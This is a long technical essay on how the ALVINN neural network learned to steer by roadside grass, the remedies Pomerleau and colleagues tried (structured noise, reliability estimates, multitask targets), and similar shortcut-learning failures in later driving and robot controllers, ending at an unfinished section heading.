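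The scanned thesis prints the inequality as "> T", which conflicts with Pomerleau's explanation. He writes that α = 0 gives a circular patch around s, and that the program leaves out a pixel when the sum exceeds T. With the printed sign, α = 0 would fill everything outside the circle. The sign must be "<" to match his explanation, but it would still be worth checking the formula against another copy, such as the 1993 book, before implementing the rule.

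The shape of a patch also depends on the scale of the weights. If α is 0.2 and T is 4, a patch extends up to 5 pixels from its starting point along a band of similar weights. Across a sharp border where the weights differ by 12, it extends only 2 pixels, because the difference uses up 2.4 of the threshold. If the difference were 0.12, as it might be with a network's raw weights, the patch would extend almost 5 pixels in every direction and be nearly round. Pomerleau gives neither a scale for the weights nor a value for T, so someone repeating the work would have to rescale the weights until the patches became elongated, like those he describes.

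In the altered image Pomerleau published, a dark patch in the upper right slants towards the vanishing point and looks much like a car passing on the right.

Following the weights also makes a patch as disruptive as possible for its size. Consider a patch of 20 pixels that turns from dark (-1) to bright (+1). If it lies along a band where every weight is 0.05, it changes the hidden unit's sum by

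20 · 0.05 · 2 = 2.0

If the patch lies across the border between two bands and covers ten weights of 0.05 and ten of -0.05, the changes cancel. The unit's sum and activation stay the same, so the network learns nothing about the patch from that unit. A patch along the band produces a large steering error if the network relies on those pixels, and back-propagation then reduces their influence.

The templates change as the network learns. If the network stops using the grass and starts using another feature near the corner, later patches will tend to follow the weights for that feature.

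### Weights and steering after retraining

Pomerleau used structured noise to train a network on the same image sequence as the network that had failed, then examined its weights and steering. The weight diagram showed smaller weights from the upper corners of the image than in the failed network. The hidden units had become mainly detectors for the line on the left side of the lane, the most reliable feature in these images. They gave little weight to the dashed line on the right, which was often hidden or missing.

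The retrained network also steered correctly on the guardrail image that the original network had gotten wrong. Over the whole test set, it was more accurate than the networks trained with Gaussian noise or no noise. Its average error on the 32 guardrail images did not differ significantly from its average on all 180 images, whereas the original network's error had more than doubled on the guardrail images.

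With only 32 related images, a modest increase in error could have gone undetected, and Pomerleau reports no details of a statistical test. But the improvement over the original network was large, and the smaller corner weights plausibly explain it. Both networks were the same size and used the same training images, so the added patches most likely caused the change.

The experiment doesn't show which parts of the algorithm were necessary. Pomerleau didn't compare his patches with plain rectangles, for example, or with patches spread evenly over the image. Rectangles in the upper corners might have removed most of the dependence on the grass without using the hidden units' weights. The comparison with rectangles is worth making first because they are much easier to program.

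### The 21.2-mile run

The retrained network crossed the bridge that had stopped the earlier network after 4.0 miles. Its best run on the same highway was 21.2 miles without human intervention, at an average of 45 miles per hour. Pomerleau also reports two highway runs of slightly over 10 miles.

The best run set a distance record for autonomous driving. Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany had held the previous record of about 12 miles, driven on a newly paved and painted stretch of autobahn closed to other traffic. ALVINN drove on an older highway that was open to traffic.

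Fourteen cars passed the vehicle during the run without disturbing the network. The earlier network had often swerved when other vehicles appeared, so the run provides direct evidence of an improvement that the guardrail images couldn't show.

The two distances are less informative about reliability. The first network failed at the first bridge, which happened to be about four miles along the road. If the bridge had been one mile along, the network would probably have managed one mile. Similarly, the 21.2 miles depend on where the next difficult stretch lay. The fivefold increase therefore reflects this highway as much as it reflects how often either network would fail on others.

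Pomerleau later accepted that his testing had been limited. Controlled experiments were hard to arrange on real roads. In *A Reply to Towell's Book Review of Neural Network Perception*, Pomerleau (1995) recalls spending a whole day on his hands and knees behind the vehicle, measuring its position and digging through leaves to find the centre of the road. He also describes a longer trial in which the company Martin Marietta trained one network for a marked two-lane road and another for a dirt road, then used them for nearly two months without retraining.

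That trial ended with two days of demonstrations on a three-quarter-mile course, before more than 200 people. Pomerleau called the evidence about changing conditions anecdotal but fairly convincing. It is much weaker evidence on whether the network ignored the roadside, because the network passed the same scenery each time it returned to the course. He also reported that his group was developing a downward-looking camera system to track lane markings, which could measure the vehicle's sideways position to within several centimetres as it drove.

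### The change in road width

The 21.2-mile run ended when the road's width changed significantly. The network couldn't handle the change, and the safety driver intervened. Pomerleau doesn't say whether the road widened or narrowed, on which side it changed, or which way the vehicle steered.

A change on the right side of the road should not have affected a network that followed only the left lane line. Some dependence on the right edge or on the total area of pavement could explain such a failure. Suppose a lane 3.7 metres wide joins the road on the right, and the network bases 10% of its estimate of the lane's position on the right edge. It would then aim 0.37 metres too far right. At 50%, the error would be 1.85 metres, or half a lane.

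If the road changed on the left, the network may have erred by following the painted line. Where a turning lane opens on the left, for instance, the line can follow the new edge of the pavement and lead the vehicle out of its lane. A network could make that mistake even if it no longer relied on the roadside.

Structured noise didn't prepare the network for either case. The program changed the brightness of patches but never moved one side of the road while keeping the steering target the same. Pomerleau left shape changes out of his noise model because the objects seen while driving are rigid. A guardrail is rigid, but the pavement's outline can still change along the road.

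A researcher could look for the remaining dependence by editing recorded images so that the pavement extends further to the right while the left line stays in place. If the hill of activation moves, the network is using something on the right. The same edit on the left, with and without moving the line, would test the other explanation. The edited images could also serve as training examples, as long as the target remains the correct path for the lane.

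Pomerleau suggested a similar addition for snow. The program could occasionally invert the brightness of a training image while keeping the same steering target. Each such addition teaches the network to ignore one more kind of change, but someone has to anticipate that change first.

### Other remedies Pomerleau considered

Even in a longer training drive, bridges would still have been too rare to stop the network from relying on the grass. Pomerleau therefore considered two ways to give rare images more influence. The network could train only on images where its steering differed from the driver's, or the error formula could penalise large mistakes much more heavily than small ones.

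A heavier penalty could have a large effect, as the invented errors from the bridge calculation show. Squaring the errors of 0.10 and 4.0 a second time gives 0.01 and 16. Using the grass then stops reducing the total error once bridge images make up about 0.06% of the set, instead of 2.4%, which is equivalent to a bridge about 2 metres long on two miles of road.

But a driver's mistake would gain influence in the same way. At 50 miles per hour, a one-second lapse of attention covers about 22 metres. If the driver steers badly then, the network's output will differ greatly from the recorded steering, and the heavier penalty will push the network towards copying the mistake.

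Pomerleau had already met this difficulty when he tried keeping the patterns with the largest errors in the training buffer. He also considered discarding the patterns with the very largest errors, which could come from the driver's mistakes. But he explains that correct steering in a new kind of scene, such as a bridge, can also produce a large error. Giving every pattern some random chance of removal at least ensured that the driver's mistakes eventually left the buffer.

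Both methods also require the vehicle to encounter a bridge during training. If the training road has none, the network's steering never differs from the driver's at a bridge, so no penalty applies. Encountering every relevant kind of object would take a much longer drive. Structured noise can teach the network to ignore a missing patch of grass even if the grass never disappears along the training road.

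Pomerleau's remaining alternative was to limit the network's connections, for example by removing those from the upper corners of the retina so that the network couldn't use the grass there. But a designer would have to decide in advance which pixels to disconnect, and the position of irrelevant features depends on the camera and the type of road. On a bend to the left, the distant part of the road moves towards the upper left corner, and a network without those connections couldn't use it. With structured noise, the corner pixels remain available, and the network learns from the altered images how much to use them.

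## Other ways of handling an unreliable cue

Even with structured noise, Pomerleau didn't expect a single network to handle every road. He trained separate networks for roads as different as one-lane and two-lane roads, so the system had to determine, while driving, which network to trust. He developed two ways to estimate a network's reliability. He doesn't report testing either one at the bridge, but his account of how they work allows a reasonable guess at how each would have reacted there.

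### The shape of the steering output

Output Appearance Reliability Estimation (OARE) uses the hill of activation. On a familiar image, the 30 outputs form a clean hill, and Pomerleau reasoned that a network with a misshapen hill is probably confused. The program fits the closest ideal hill to the outputs, which it does anyway to read off the steering direction, and adds up the squared differences:

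E = (a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)² + … + (a₃₀ − t₃₀)²

Here aᵢ is the net input to output unit i (the weighted sum before tanh is applied), and tᵢ is the net input that would produce the ideal hill.

Comparing activations would have been simpler, but the tanh function hides the first signs of trouble. When support for a direction weakens, the hill loses the top of its peak first. An output that should be at 0.99 but reaches only 0.95 lacks 0.81 of net input, while one that is at 0.50 instead of 0.54 lacks only 0.05. Switching to net inputs raised the correlation between E and the network's likelihood of error by 0.1 to 0.2. (Anyone repeating the calculation has to keep the ideal outputs slightly inside the range from -1 to 1, because an output of exactly 1 would need an infinite net input.)

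Pomerleau tested the measure on a road that starts as a single lane and becomes a two-lane street. A person drove while the computer recorded E and the difference between the driver's steering and that of a network trained on single-lane roads. The correlation between the two was 0.87 and averaged 0.82 over several trials on different types of road. E jumped at two forks, where the outputs formed one hill for each branch. On the two-lane street, the outputs favoured a single direction to the left, but the hill had no sharp peak.

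The system could slow the vehicle when E rose. It could also use the jump at a fork to recognise an intersection, then choose the left or right hill according to a rough map. The vehicle drove a 400-metre course with three intersections this way. When several networks ran at once, the system could follow the one with the cleanest output. When the camera signal failed on a single-lane road, the system switched to a network that steered by laser reflectance images.

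Similar measures had worked poorly for recognising digits and speech. Linden and Kindermann had found that digit networks often classified random patterns as one particular digit with high confidence. Pomerleau's explanation was that telling a 5 from a 6 can depend on a few pixels, so those pixels need enough weight to change the answer by themselves. He argued that no single feature has that much weight in driving, so a clean hill requires many features to agree, and they are usually right when they do. The output code matters for the same reason. The correlation between E and the steering error was only about 0.3 with the one-unit-on code, which forces the network to draw sharp distinctions from small details.

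The highway network that steered by the grass doesn't fit this argument. Its many grass pixels belonged to one object and changed together. When a barrier replaced the grass, these pixels could together have produced a clean hill at the wrong steering direction. E would then have stayed low while the vehicle swerved. Alternatively, the barrier could have produced a combination of hidden-unit activations that never occurred in training, which would probably have distorted the hill. Pomerleau could have checked which happened by calculating E for his 32 guardrail images, but he doesn't report doing so.

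He does describe a milder failure. He trained a network on artificial two-lane roads with unbroken lines, then showed it an image in which a long section of the right-hand line was missing. The output hardly changed and was even slightly closer to the ideal hill than on a normal image. The network steered straight ahead, which was reasonable. But such a gap can also mark an exit ramp that the vehicle should take, and the shape of the output did not indicate that possibility.

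### Rebuilding the image from the hidden units

The second estimate, Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation (IRRE), compares the camera image with a copy rebuilt from the hidden units. Four hidden units can't encode every arrangement of 960 pixels, so they encode the features that varied in training, and the copy of an unfamiliar scene should be inaccurate.

Pomerleau tried three ways of rebuilding the image. In one, network inversion, the program starts from the ideal output and repeatedly adjusts the image until the network produces that output. But many different images require the same steering, and the method blends them. When he trained a network on two artificial roads in different positions that both required driving straight ahead, inversion produced a picture with both roads superimposed.

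The next method, backdriving, runs the incoming weights in reverse:

rᵢ = tanh(wᵢ₁h₁ + wᵢ₂h₂ + wᵢ₃h₃ + wᵢ₄h₄)

where rᵢ is the rebuilt brightness of pixel i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between that pixel and hidden unit j, and hⱼ is the unit's activation. The rebuilt image is therefore a mixture of the four receptive fields from the weight diagrams, in proportions set by the current image. On the test road, the resulting error had a correlation of 0.76 with the steering error, lower than OARE's 0.87. It rose, for example, on a left turn sharper than most of those in training, although the network steered through it correctly.

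The best results came from adding 960 outputs and training the network to reproduce its input there while also learning to steer. With four hidden units, this adds at least 3,840 weights and roughly doubles the size of the network. Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, measures the match between the input image I and the rebuilt image R with the correlation coefficient

ρ = (mean of I·R − mean of I · mean of R) / (σ_I · σ_R)

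where I·R is the pixel-by-pixel product and the σ's are the standard deviations. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Unlike a plain pixel-by-pixel distance, it doesn't change if one image is uniformly brighter or has more contrast than the other.

On the same kind of test road, this error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error, slightly higher than OARE's 0.90 for the same network. But the reconstruction gave more information about the cause. At a fork, the rebuilt image showed two roads superimposed. When Pomerleau tried the image with the missing section of line, the rebuilt image contained an unbroken line, and subtracting one image from the other showed exactly where the gap was.

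Pomerleau also used IRRE to choose between networks. The one-lane network had a low reconstruction error on one-lane roads and a high one on two-lane roads, and the two-lane network did the opposite. By always following the network with the lowest error, the system drove the Navlab on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Earlier methods had used a separate gating network to weight the outputs of several expert networks. Unlike OARE and IRRE, which score each network separately, those weights measure only how suitable one expert is compared with the others, so a gated system would keep blending the outputs even if none of them suited the road.

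### A size bias in the reconstruction error

IRRE would probably have reacted strongly to the bridge. Much of the upper left corner was dark in every training image, so the network would tend to rebuild that area as dark, but the barrier was bright. However, the reconstruction error has its own bias. In an invented image of 100 pixels, 80 show bright pavement (+1), 15 show dark grass (-1) and 5 show a dark yellow line (-1). The table assumes that the network rebuilds this familiar image whatever the camera shows.

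| Camera image | Correlation with rebuilt image | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Line missing | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Dark car covering 15 pixels of pavement | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Bright barrier in place of the grass | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The missing line produces the smallest error of the three changes, although it should worry a driver most. The error depends on how many pixels changed, not on whether the steering used them. If a network that steered by the line rebuilt the same image, its error at the bridge would also be 0.54, and the alarm would be false.

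Pomerleau recognised that OARE can overestimate a network's reliability in a new situation, and that IRRE can underestimate it when the new feature is irrelevant. He suggested that a combination might work best. At the bridge, the two could easily have disagreed, with a clean hill in the output but a poor reconstruction of the input. The system would then have needed a rule for choosing between them, and the right choice depends on whether the network steers by the grass.

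A warning also has to lead to some action. If another network suits the road, the system can switch to it. With a single highway network, the system could have slowed down or alerted the safety driver. Either would have been safer than a swerve at full speed, but the vehicle still wouldn't have crossed the bridge by itself.

Reconstruction is still used for this purpose. *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) combines it with a probabilistic estimate of how competent an image classifier is on a given input, because such classifiers tend to be overconfident.

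Another drawback of IRRE is that the network has to reproduce the whole image, so back-propagation adjusts the hidden units to encode everything that varies in it, including irrelevant features. A large patch of grass contributes far more to the reconstruction error than a thin line does, so this training could strengthen the cue that caused the failure. Pomerleau saw no loss of steering accuracy in his tests. He considered giving the reconstruction its own hidden units, but didn't know whether the reconstruction error would then still predict steering mistakes.

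### Extra targets for road edges and lane lines

Extra outputs can also help a network learn useful features. Rich Caruana, another researcher at Carnegie Mellon, trained networks to predict several properties of a road along with the steering direction. Caruana (1997) notes in *Multitask Learning* that networks trained only to steer often ignore lane markings, which cover little of the image, aren't always present and often change in appearance. If a network must also output the position of the line, back-propagation pushes the hidden units to retain information about it.

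Caruana simplified ALVINN's task to run many experiments. He changed Pomerleau's road simulator to produce a single row of 32 pixels instead of the full 30 by 32 image, which removed the visible curvature of the road. The simulator also supplied eight extra targets:

- the positions of the left edge, right edge, centre of the road and centre line
- the brightness of the road, the ground beside it and the centre line
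- whether the road had one lane or two

He compared a network that had 16 hidden units and all nine outputs to networks that had a single output and 2, 4, 8 or 16 hidden units. The table gives some of the average errors on new images over ten runs.

| Target | Best single-output network | Nine-output network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.069 | 0.058 | -15.9% |
| Left edge | 0.069 | 0.062 | -10.1% |
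| Right edge | 0.056 | 0.051 | -8.9% |
| One or two lanes | 0.178 | 0.156 | -12.4% |
| Position of centre line | 0.152 | 0.151 | -0.7% |

All of these changes except the last are statistically significant. The steering result is also conservative, because Caruana chose the best of four sizes for the single-output networks but didn't tune the size of the other one. Compared with the average single-output network, the error fell by 27.7%. (His earlier paper, Caruana, in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, gives the same errors but larger percentages, 19.0 and 38.4, because it divides by the error of the nine-output network.)

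To test whether the advantage came from the information in the extra targets, Caruana shuffled those targets among the training images, so each image kept its correct steering direction but received another image's edges and lines. The advantage disappeared, which rules out explanations such as the extra outputs helping by adding noise.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that the extra targets helped the network detect lane lines. The nine-output network located the centre line no better than the others. The improvement in steering may have come mainly from the road edges and the number of lanes, which the network did learn better. Caruana didn't remove the extra targets one at a time, so the table doesn't show which of them improved steering.

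His training roads also differed from Pomerleau's highway. The simulator could vary their width and number of lanes, so the positions of a line and the roadside could vary separately. On the highway, the two moved together, so a hidden unit that measured the grass could have predicted both the line's position and the steering direction. Adding a line target to the highway training set might therefore have changed very little. It could help more when combined with structured noise, because the line target would stay the same when the program altered the grass.

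The simulator could supply the extra targets because it had drawn the lines, but on a real road the positions of the lines have to be measured. Caruana suggested measuring the road markings as the vehicle passes them, when they are easy to detect, and pairing those measurements with images recorded a moment earlier. The network needs the measurements only during training. The downward-looking camera that Pomerleau's group was developing could have provided them.

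To test on real images, Caruana used a robot's photographs of doors. People marked features such as door frames by hand, and using these as extra targets reduced the error in locating the doorknob by 23.5%. He didn't repeat the steering experiment on real roads.

### Suppressing what the network did not predict

Shumeet Baluja, also at Carnegie Mellon, worked with Pomerleau on a filter that removes distractions from the image before the network uses it. It builds on IRRE but avoids training the hidden units to encode irrelevant features:

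1. The network learns its main task, such as locating a lane marking.
2. A separate set of weights learns to predict the next camera image from the hidden units. The prediction error changes only these weights and not the hidden units themselves.
3. When the next image arrives, the program compares each pixel with its predicted value.
4. The program weakens the pixels that differ from the prediction and passes the filtered image to the network.

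The hidden units contain only the information the main task requires, so they can't predict a passing car or a stray mark. The filter therefore suppresses such features.

Baluja and Pomerleau, in *Using a Saliency Map for Active Spatial Selective Attention*, first tested the idea on artificial images. In one task, the network had to locate a slightly tilted line, about nine pixels wide, that moved a little between images. False lines, which differed from the real one only in position and tilt, appeared at random. Only the earlier images could show which line was real. The next table gives the average error in output units, out of a possible 49, for networks trained with one false line in every image.

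| False lines in test images | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 9.7 |

The filter helped a lot when there were false lines but hurt slightly when there were none, because an imperfect prediction also weakens parts of the real line.

In *Using Expectation to Guide Processing*, Baluja then applied the method to about 1,200 images of city and residential streets in Pittsburgh. The images came from a camera on the left side of a later test vehicle, Navlab 5, pointed down and slightly ahead. Someone labeled the lane marking's position in each image by hand, and the network learned to place its hill of activation there. The filter weakened a second lane marking, a passing car and an unexpectedly bright roadside. The average error in locating the marking was 20% lower with the filter than without it, and the improvement held over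 several runs with different starting weights. Baluja measured this on recorded images, so the network's output did not affect the vehicle's path.

*Expectation-based selective attention for visual monitoring and control of a robot vehicle* (Baluja and Pomerleau, 1997) presents the method as a way to handle difficult scenes that would confuse ALVINN. But the bridge is a harder case than a passing car, because the network's main task had made the grass relevant. The hidden units encoded the grass, so they would have predicted it in the next image, and the filter would have left it unchanged on every ordinary stretch of road. In Baluja's street experiment, the hand-marked targets had already made the lane marking the important feature.

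The filter might still have softened the swerve. In Baluja's version, a pixel that differs from its prediction moves towards a background value, either its average in the training images or a uniform mid-grey. The earlier worked example had 30 corner pixels, each with a weight of -0.05, and a contribution of -0.5 from the rest of the image and the bias. Of those pixels, 20 always showed grass. If the other ten showed grass half the time and the filter replaced the barrier completely, the hidden unit would respond as follows:

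| Corner of the image at the bridge | Total sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, without the filter | -2.0 | -0.96 |
| Barrier replaced by mid-grey | -0.5 | -0.46 |
| Barrier replaced by the training average | 0.5 | 0.46 |

An activation of 0.46 also corresponds to a vehicle centred in its lane. With the training average, the network would therefore drive as if nothing had happened, but the corner would no longer indicate the vehicle's position. If the vehicle entered an 80-metre bridge with its heading one degree off, it would drift about 1.4 metres sideways by the far end unless the network could correct its course using the lane line.

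Baluja says the filter can be used only when the relevant features are predictable and the distractions are either unpredictable or unrelated to the task. He also used expectations to remove distractions when tracking a person's hand in cluttered images. To avoid obstacles, a system should instead emphasise unexpected objects. On the Navlab, a separate module handled obstacle avoidance.

### Separate estimates of curvature and position

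By the mid-1990s, Pomerleau was working on a system that, unlike ALVINN, did not go from image to steering in a single learned step. *RALPH* (Pomerleau, 1995) introduces the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler as a way to prevent crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road. Such crashes killed nearly 15,000 people a year in the United States, often because the driver was inattentive or impaired.

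*Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler*, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page, describes how RALPH samples the camera image, then determines the road's curvature and the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane. RALPH combines these two measurements into a steering command. It can send the command to Navlab 5's steering motor, or compare it with the driver's steering and give a warning if the vehicle seems to be leaving the road.

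In July 1995, Pomerleau and the doctoral student Todd Jochem took RALPH across the United States in a minivan. *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) recounts the trip under its original name, "No Hands Across America". *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) gives the distance as 2,850 miles. That is the length of the whole trip, whereas ALVINN's 21.2 miles was a single run without intervention, so the two distances aren't comparable.

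RALPH calculates the road's curvature and the vehicle's lane position in separate steps, while ALVINN never calculates either explicitly. If RALPH swerved at a bridge, an engineer could check which of the two values was wrong. A program could also reject impossible values. At 50 miles per hour, a vehicle travels about 2.2 metres in a tenth of a second, so it can't have moved two metres sideways in that time on an ordinary highway. The activations of ALVINN's hidden units aren't measured in metres or any other physical unit, so somebody has to work out what they mean before setting limits for them.

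Separate steps still don't guarantee that a system will ignore the roadside. The program has to find the centre of the lane in an image that may also contain grass, barriers and other cars. If its estimate of the centre depends on the grass, replacing the grass with a barrier could shift that estimate. An engineer could test for this by altering only the roadside and checking whether the estimated curvature or lane position changes.

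## Doing the same with larger learned controllers

Pomerleau could show nearly all of ALVINN in four small pictures because it had only one layer of hidden units between the camera image and the steering. Newer controllers have many layers. PilotNet, NVIDIA's network for steering a car from camera images, has 250,000 parameters according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019). That is about 60 times as many as ALVINN, and some robot controllers now have billions. Each step of Pomerleau's work has a counterpart in these larger networks, but each counterpart brings a new difficulty.

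| Step with ALVINN | Counterpart in a larger network | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Draw each hidden unit's weights | Map the influential image regions, or split a layer's activations into features | The map or a feature's label may be wrong |
| Move the road through the image | Edit one object in a realistic scene | The edit may change other things too |
| Trace the failure to the corner pixels | Change an internal feature and record the action | Several features may carry the same information |
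| Retrain with artificial patches | Add or rebalance demonstrations | Someone has to know which cue to vary |
| Drive over the bridge again | Let the controller act in altered scenes | Tests on recorded images can miss the failure |

### Why the first layer no longer shows the cue

PilotNet processes images mainly in convolutional layers, where a small filter slides across the image and a grid called a feature map holds its response at each position. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A filter in the first layer covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 75 weights. These weights are easy to draw, but a patch that small can show little more than a short edge or a spot of colour.

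The same edge filter responds to many different objects. Suppose a row of eight pixels has dark grass (-1) on the first two, a dark line (-1) on the fifth and bright pavement (+1) everywhere else. A filter with the weights (-1, 1) responds most strongly where a bright pixel follows a dark one:

| Pixels under the filter | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
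| Response | 0 | 2 | 0 | -2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The sliding filter's response is 2 at both the edge of the grass and the right edge of the line. Weights in later layers determine which of these responses affects the steering, so two networks with identical first layers could steer by different cues. ALVINN's diagrams revealed the grass because each incoming weight, unlike a sliding filter's, belonged to a fixed place in the image.

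Drawing the later layers doesn't solve the problem. The filter sizes and step lengths that Bojarski and colleagues give imply that a unit in PilotNet's second convolutional layer depends on a patch 13 pixels wide, and one in the fifth on a patch 61 pixels wide, which could contain a whole car. But the fifth layer's inputs come in an arbitrary order, like those of the speech network's second layer, so its weights don't form a picture of the car. Individual units also often respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks store more features than they have units. A model with three billion weights would also need about three million diagrams the size of ALVINN's.

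### PilotNet's influence maps

PilotNet learned much as ALVINN did, from a human driver's steering and from extra images that simulated a car off-centre or turned. To find out which parts of an image mattered, Bojarski and colleagues used the feature maps instead of the weights. They averaged the maps in each layer, enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, and multiplied it by that layer's average. They repeated this down to the input image. A region stays bright in the final map only if the network responds strongly there in every layer.

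The maps highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. They highlighted parked cars on a street without lane markings, and the grass at the edge of the road in another scene.

This calculation never uses the three fully connected layers, which turn the feature maps into a steering value, so a region could look bright even if those layers ignored it. To check whether the bright regions affected steering, the researchers shifted them sideways, with a margin of 30 pixels, and left the background in place. They then shifted only the background. Across 200 images, moving the bright regions changed the median steering output almost as much as moving the whole image did, while moving the background had a much smaller effect.

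The test is good evidence that the selected regions together supplied most of the information about where to steer, but it doesn't separate the cues within them. If a lane line and the grass beside it both lie in the selected area, they move together, as they do in a sweep of ALVINN's road images. The 30-pixel margin makes it more likely that the area includes both. The ALVINN network that steered by the grass would probably have passed the same test, since moving the corner of the image would have changed its steering far more than moving the centre.

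Bojarski and colleagues took the highlighted grass as a sign that PilotNet uses visual cues the way human drivers do. But neither the map nor the shift test shows what PilotNet would do if a barrier replaced the grass.

### Cues that follow from the driver's own actions

Imitation can also fail because of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives by itself, nobody brakes first, so the light stays off and the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better.

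De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: the control problems MountainCar and Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave one network in each pair the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The networks given this action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as their counterparts, or never did. In Pong, the network given the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when it played.

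They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V. Adding the car's past path to the input improved predictions on recorded driving, but the distance driven fell by 46% and the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. This is consistent with causal confusion, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse.

The highway grass matches this account in one respect. It predicted the driver's steering without being what the driver was trying to follow, and the training error gave no warning. The two cases differ in why the cue worked and in what made it fail:

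| | Brake light | Highway grass |
|---|---|---|
| Why the cue accompanies the right action | Braking switches it on | The vehicle's position affects both the grass in the image and the correct steering |
| What breaks the connection | The network takes over from the driver | A barrier replaces the grass |
| Would recordings of human driving expose the fault? | Hardly, because the light still accompanies braking | Yes, if they include barriers |
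| Would corrections from an expert on the training road help? | Yes, they would include braking with the light off | No, the grass is always there |

ALVINN's cue kept working for four miles after the network took over, but a network that relied on the brake light would fail the first time it needed to stop.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can act with any subset of its input variables hidden, then try different subsets in the environment and keep those that earn the highest reward. With 30 variables there are about a billion subsets, so the program estimates each variable's value separately. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trial runs closed most of the gap. Such trials would have helped ALVINN only if some included a bridge.

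The method also needs inputs that separate the cues. Results got worse when the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables together. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading cue to simplified environments by hand. It focuses on networks that copy the previous action when given a history of observations. Driving researchers are still working on the problem. In *CausalVAD* (2026), Tang, Zhou and colleagues propose a training module to counter it and report greater robustness to biased data.

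### Camera viewpoint as a shortcut

Many recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three controllers trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead picked up a Coke can, which is a task from a different part of the collection.

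Xing and colleagues explain this by the way laboratories collect data. Each one films a few tasks from a few viewpoints, so the viewpoint reveals the task. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the connection between task and viewpoint as

I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the connection is perfect, at 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in every combination, C is 8 and I falls to 0.33.

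They then fine-tuned the model π0 on a real robot arm. In the first dataset, each of two objects was shown from only one of two camera positions. The researchers tested the model on the missing combinations and judged how far it did the task it had seen from that camera position instead of the task it was given.

| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success rate on new combinations |
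|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| With software-generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The generated images served the same purpose as Pomerleau's artificial patches. The third object worked even better, although it added no examples of the missing combinations. But variety alone isn't enough. In simulation, one model's success on new combinations fell to zero when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but shared none between tasks.

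The real-arm experiment used few objects and only two viewpoints, and the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. They acknowledge that they can't say which shortcuts a model learns from a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

Researchers can also search for the demonstrations that cause a failure. In a task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with one background colour. On the white background, the robot often pulled horizontally and knocked the top book down, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations behind the failures, and success rose to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the data.

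### Moving activations from one task to another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened inside the network instead. They recorded a robot model's internal activations during one task, then inserted them into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. They wanted to know whether the activations represented a goal, such as picking up a cup, or a movement to a particular place.

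In the model π0.5, researchers replaced activations in two late layers of the part that generates movements. The robot then succeeded at its new task in only 2.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Among the time steps where its movement clearly resembled one task more than the other, 99.6% matched the old task. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. The match rate was above 96% in two other models, but only 52% and 57% in another two. It also excludes steps where the movement resembled both tasks about equally, which made up 60% of the steps in one model.

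On a real arm, the inserted activations made the robot perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It did so in 1 of 97 control trials. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with inserted activations.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why small displacements of objects can make such models fail. The test doesn't establish that explanation. The activations were recorded with the object in its old position, so they would contain that position even if the model located the object afresh in every image. Without the inserted activations, the arm did go to the displaced object. The experiment shows that these layers tie a movement to a place, but only tests with moved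 objects can show whether the model normally fails to update that place.

Their tests with altered instructions are easier to interpret. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. A simple classifier could identify what kind of instruction the model had received from activations in the late layers, with more than 99% accuracy, so the instruction had reached those layers but had little effect on behavior. The instruction mattered more when the scene didn't reveal the goal. In one group of such tasks, an empty instruction cut success from 92.6% to 5.8%.

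### Features inside driving models

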